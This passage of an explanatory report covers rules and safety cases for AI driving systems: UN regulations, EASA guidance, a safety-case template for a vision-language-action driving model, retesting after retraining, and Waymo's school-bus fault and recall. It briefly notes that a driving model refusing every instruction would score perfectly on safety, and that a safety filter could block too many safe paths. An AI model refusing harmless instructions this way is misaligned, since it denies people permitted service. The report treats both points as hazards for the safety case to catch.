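| Safety management system | Procedures, past decisions, the names of those responsible | None |
| Safety case | The argument and its evidence | Internals only if a claim concerns how the model reaches its decisions |
| Credible test methods | Matching runs in simulation and in reality | Permission to run the model |
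| In-service reporting | Incidents, and how often the situation arose | None |
| Onboard data storage | Who was in control, motion data, images | None, though readable outputs help to explain the event |

Even testing whether a stop arm causes the car to stop requires only permission to run the planner on edited scenes, so the rules can apply to any design, including a single network that turns pixels into steering commands. But a manufacturer can comply fully and still be unable to explain a failure.

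The drafters chose to rely on these kinds of evidence more than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Developers could train their systems to pass a fixed test, and a short list of tests can't cover the situations that arise in a city. But a fixed test would be easier to apply, and under the chosen approach two authorities may judge the same safety case differently. A guidance document should reduce this risk, but the forum will not vote on it before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China's representative said the country is writing more detailed national rules, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, and GlobalAutoRegs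 lists this proposal among the candidate amendments.

### What is binding

Once in force, Regulation No. 185 will bind manufacturers that seek approval in a country that applies it. The Global Technical Regulation does not apply to manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it, and a country that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles are already law.

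Two other documents for road vehicles are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. UL 4600, an American standard, lists the topics that an autonomous product's safety case should cover and calls for an independent assessment, but sets no acceptable crash rate. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on AI components and supplements ISO 26262. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO uses to publish guidance before it has agreed on a full standard.

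Aviation has binding certification rules for aircraft, with or without AI, but its rules specific to AI are less advanced. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance for AI systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. The guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning, but not reinforcement-learning agents like the one planned for London's airspace. That agent would also come under Britain's own regulator, not EASA. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with acceptable means of compliance. Manufacturers would not have to use these means even after adoption, since they can propose another way of meeting the law.

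EASA's guidance goes further than the UN rules do in covering how developers build and explain a model. EASA asks for evidence about the data, the training process and the explanations people receive. But it wrote the guidance for AI that a pilot or controller can overrule, and a driverless taxi has nobody in that position.

### A safety case for a driving model

The UN rules require a safety case but don't dictate its structure. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers safety case templates for vision-language-action models that follow a user's instructions. Its example is SimLingo, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator using only a camera.

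Gerhard Yu's team begins with a hazard analysis that lists five functions, such as interpreting the camera images and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing. For each combination, analysts ask what would happen if the function failed, and rate how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. The team also adds "safe events", which describe the right response to a harmless instruction, because otherwise a car that refused every instruction would score perfectly on safety.

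The top claim of the resulting argument is that SimLingo is safe enough to use when it drives in CARLA, with one type of sensor, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Sub-claims include that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. Analysts divide these sub-claims by driving situation until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The table outlines how the control points could supply that evidence for a model of this kind.

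| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | Control point | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model interprets camera images properly | Detection rates in labelled scenes | Readable scene description | The planner ignores what the model detects |
| Its commentary fits the situation | Comparison with the scene, and reruns with edited text | Written reasons | The text is true but has no effect on the path |
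| It rejects an instruction to overtake into oncoming traffic | Simulated instructions, and a log of blocked paths | Stress tests and safety filter | The filter relies on the same faulty detection |
| It accepts a safe instruction to overtake | Share of harmless instructions it carries out | Stress tests | The filter blocks too many safe paths |

For the third row alone, as with safe stops, supporting a claim of 99% reliability would take about 300 correct refusals in a row for each situation, or about 2,700 for all nine. The tests should also differ enough from one another to count separately.

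The templates make it easier for a reviewer to see which situations have no evidence. But the procedure is to build claims and then search the system's documentation for evidence supporting each one. A reviewer should search just as hard for evidence against them. The conditions also limit the conclusion, so success in CARLA doesn't show that SimLingo would be safe on a street in Austin. And since the two templates concern instructions, they would not have covered the school-bus fault, which involved no instruction from a passenger. Gerhard Yu's team plans to extend the templates to other cases, including ambiguous instructions and conflicting sensor information.

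### What to test again after retraining

A safety case describes one version of the software. Under the process published in *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo applies the analysis behind its first driverless release to later changes that matter for safety, including software updates, new areas and new vehicles. Twelve acceptance criteria cover matters such as whether the system meets its requirements, how well it performs where it will drive, and whether monitoring can catch new risks. A steering committee and the Safety Board help keep the remaining risk within targets set beforehand.

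For the kinds of evidence that earlier sections described, a sensible division after retraining would be:

| Evidence | What to do |
|---|---|
| Driving tests and simulated scenes | Run them again, and search for new failures |
| Proofs about the planner's network | Repeat them |
| Meanings of internal features, effects of written reasons | Test them again |
| Error bounds and alarm thresholds | Recalibrate them for the new model |
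| How often the checker shares the planner's errors | Measure it again |
| Proofs about the safety filter | Keep them if the filter and its assumptions are unchanged |
| Tests of brakes and sensors | Keep them if the hardware is unchanged |

Waymo's August 2025 release shows the risk of retesting only the parts that changed. Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users, and the failure appeared in its response to school buses. Rerunning old school-bus scenes would have exposed the fault only if the simulated traffic caused the new software to predict that the car was in the way. Engineers therefore have to trace which decisions use the changed output and test those too, which in a single large network may mean almost every decision.

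Urgent repairs leave less time for review. Waymo began deploying its fix six days after deciding to issue it. A longer review would have left cars with a known fault on the road, and a shorter one would have increased the risk of introducing another fault. Restricting service around school hours would have let engineers keep testing while the cars stayed away from loading buses. Losing up to eight hours of service each school day would have been expensive for Waymo, but the district's demand for this restriction was reasonable while violations continued and nobody knew whether the fix had worked.

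Regulators differ on who must approve an update. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to manage software updates and to consult the approval authority when an update affects something it approved. US manufacturers can install an update without prior approval, though they remain accountable for it afterwards. This allowed Waymo to repair its fleet quickly in November, but also to release the faulty software in August before anyone outside the company had examined it.

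### Who checks the manufacturer's argument

The manufacturer chooses the claims in its safety case, runs most of the tests and decides which results to include. It also loses money every week a release is late. Even honest engineers may stop looking for problems once the argument seems complete. The recall lends some support to this criticism, since Waymo assured the district that updates were in place when some of its cars had not yet received them. Waymo also relied on its own risk analysis when it considered a recall.

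It still makes sense for manufacturers to write the safety case, because nobody else knows the system as well and a regulator that wrote it would end up defending its own work. The usual safeguard is an independent audit. The UN rules require one for the safety management system, and under Regulation No. 185 an approval authority also assesses the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale.

How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor may do. An auditor who only reads documents can confirm that a company has a process for approving updates and that the right committee signed a release. To discover that the release would drive past a stopped school bus, the auditor has to run it in scenes the company didn't choose. An auditor whose next contract depends on the manufacturer also has a reason to overlook problems. A stronger arrangement would let auditors choose secret test scenes, see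 the raw incident data and publish a refusal. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules as a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

Independent records also help, because an auditor can compare them with the company's account. The cameras on Austin's school buses belonged to the school district and recorded violations regardless of what Waymo's software had detected. Few other road rules are monitored independently. If a robotaxi cuts off a cyclist without touching them, the only recording may be the operator's.
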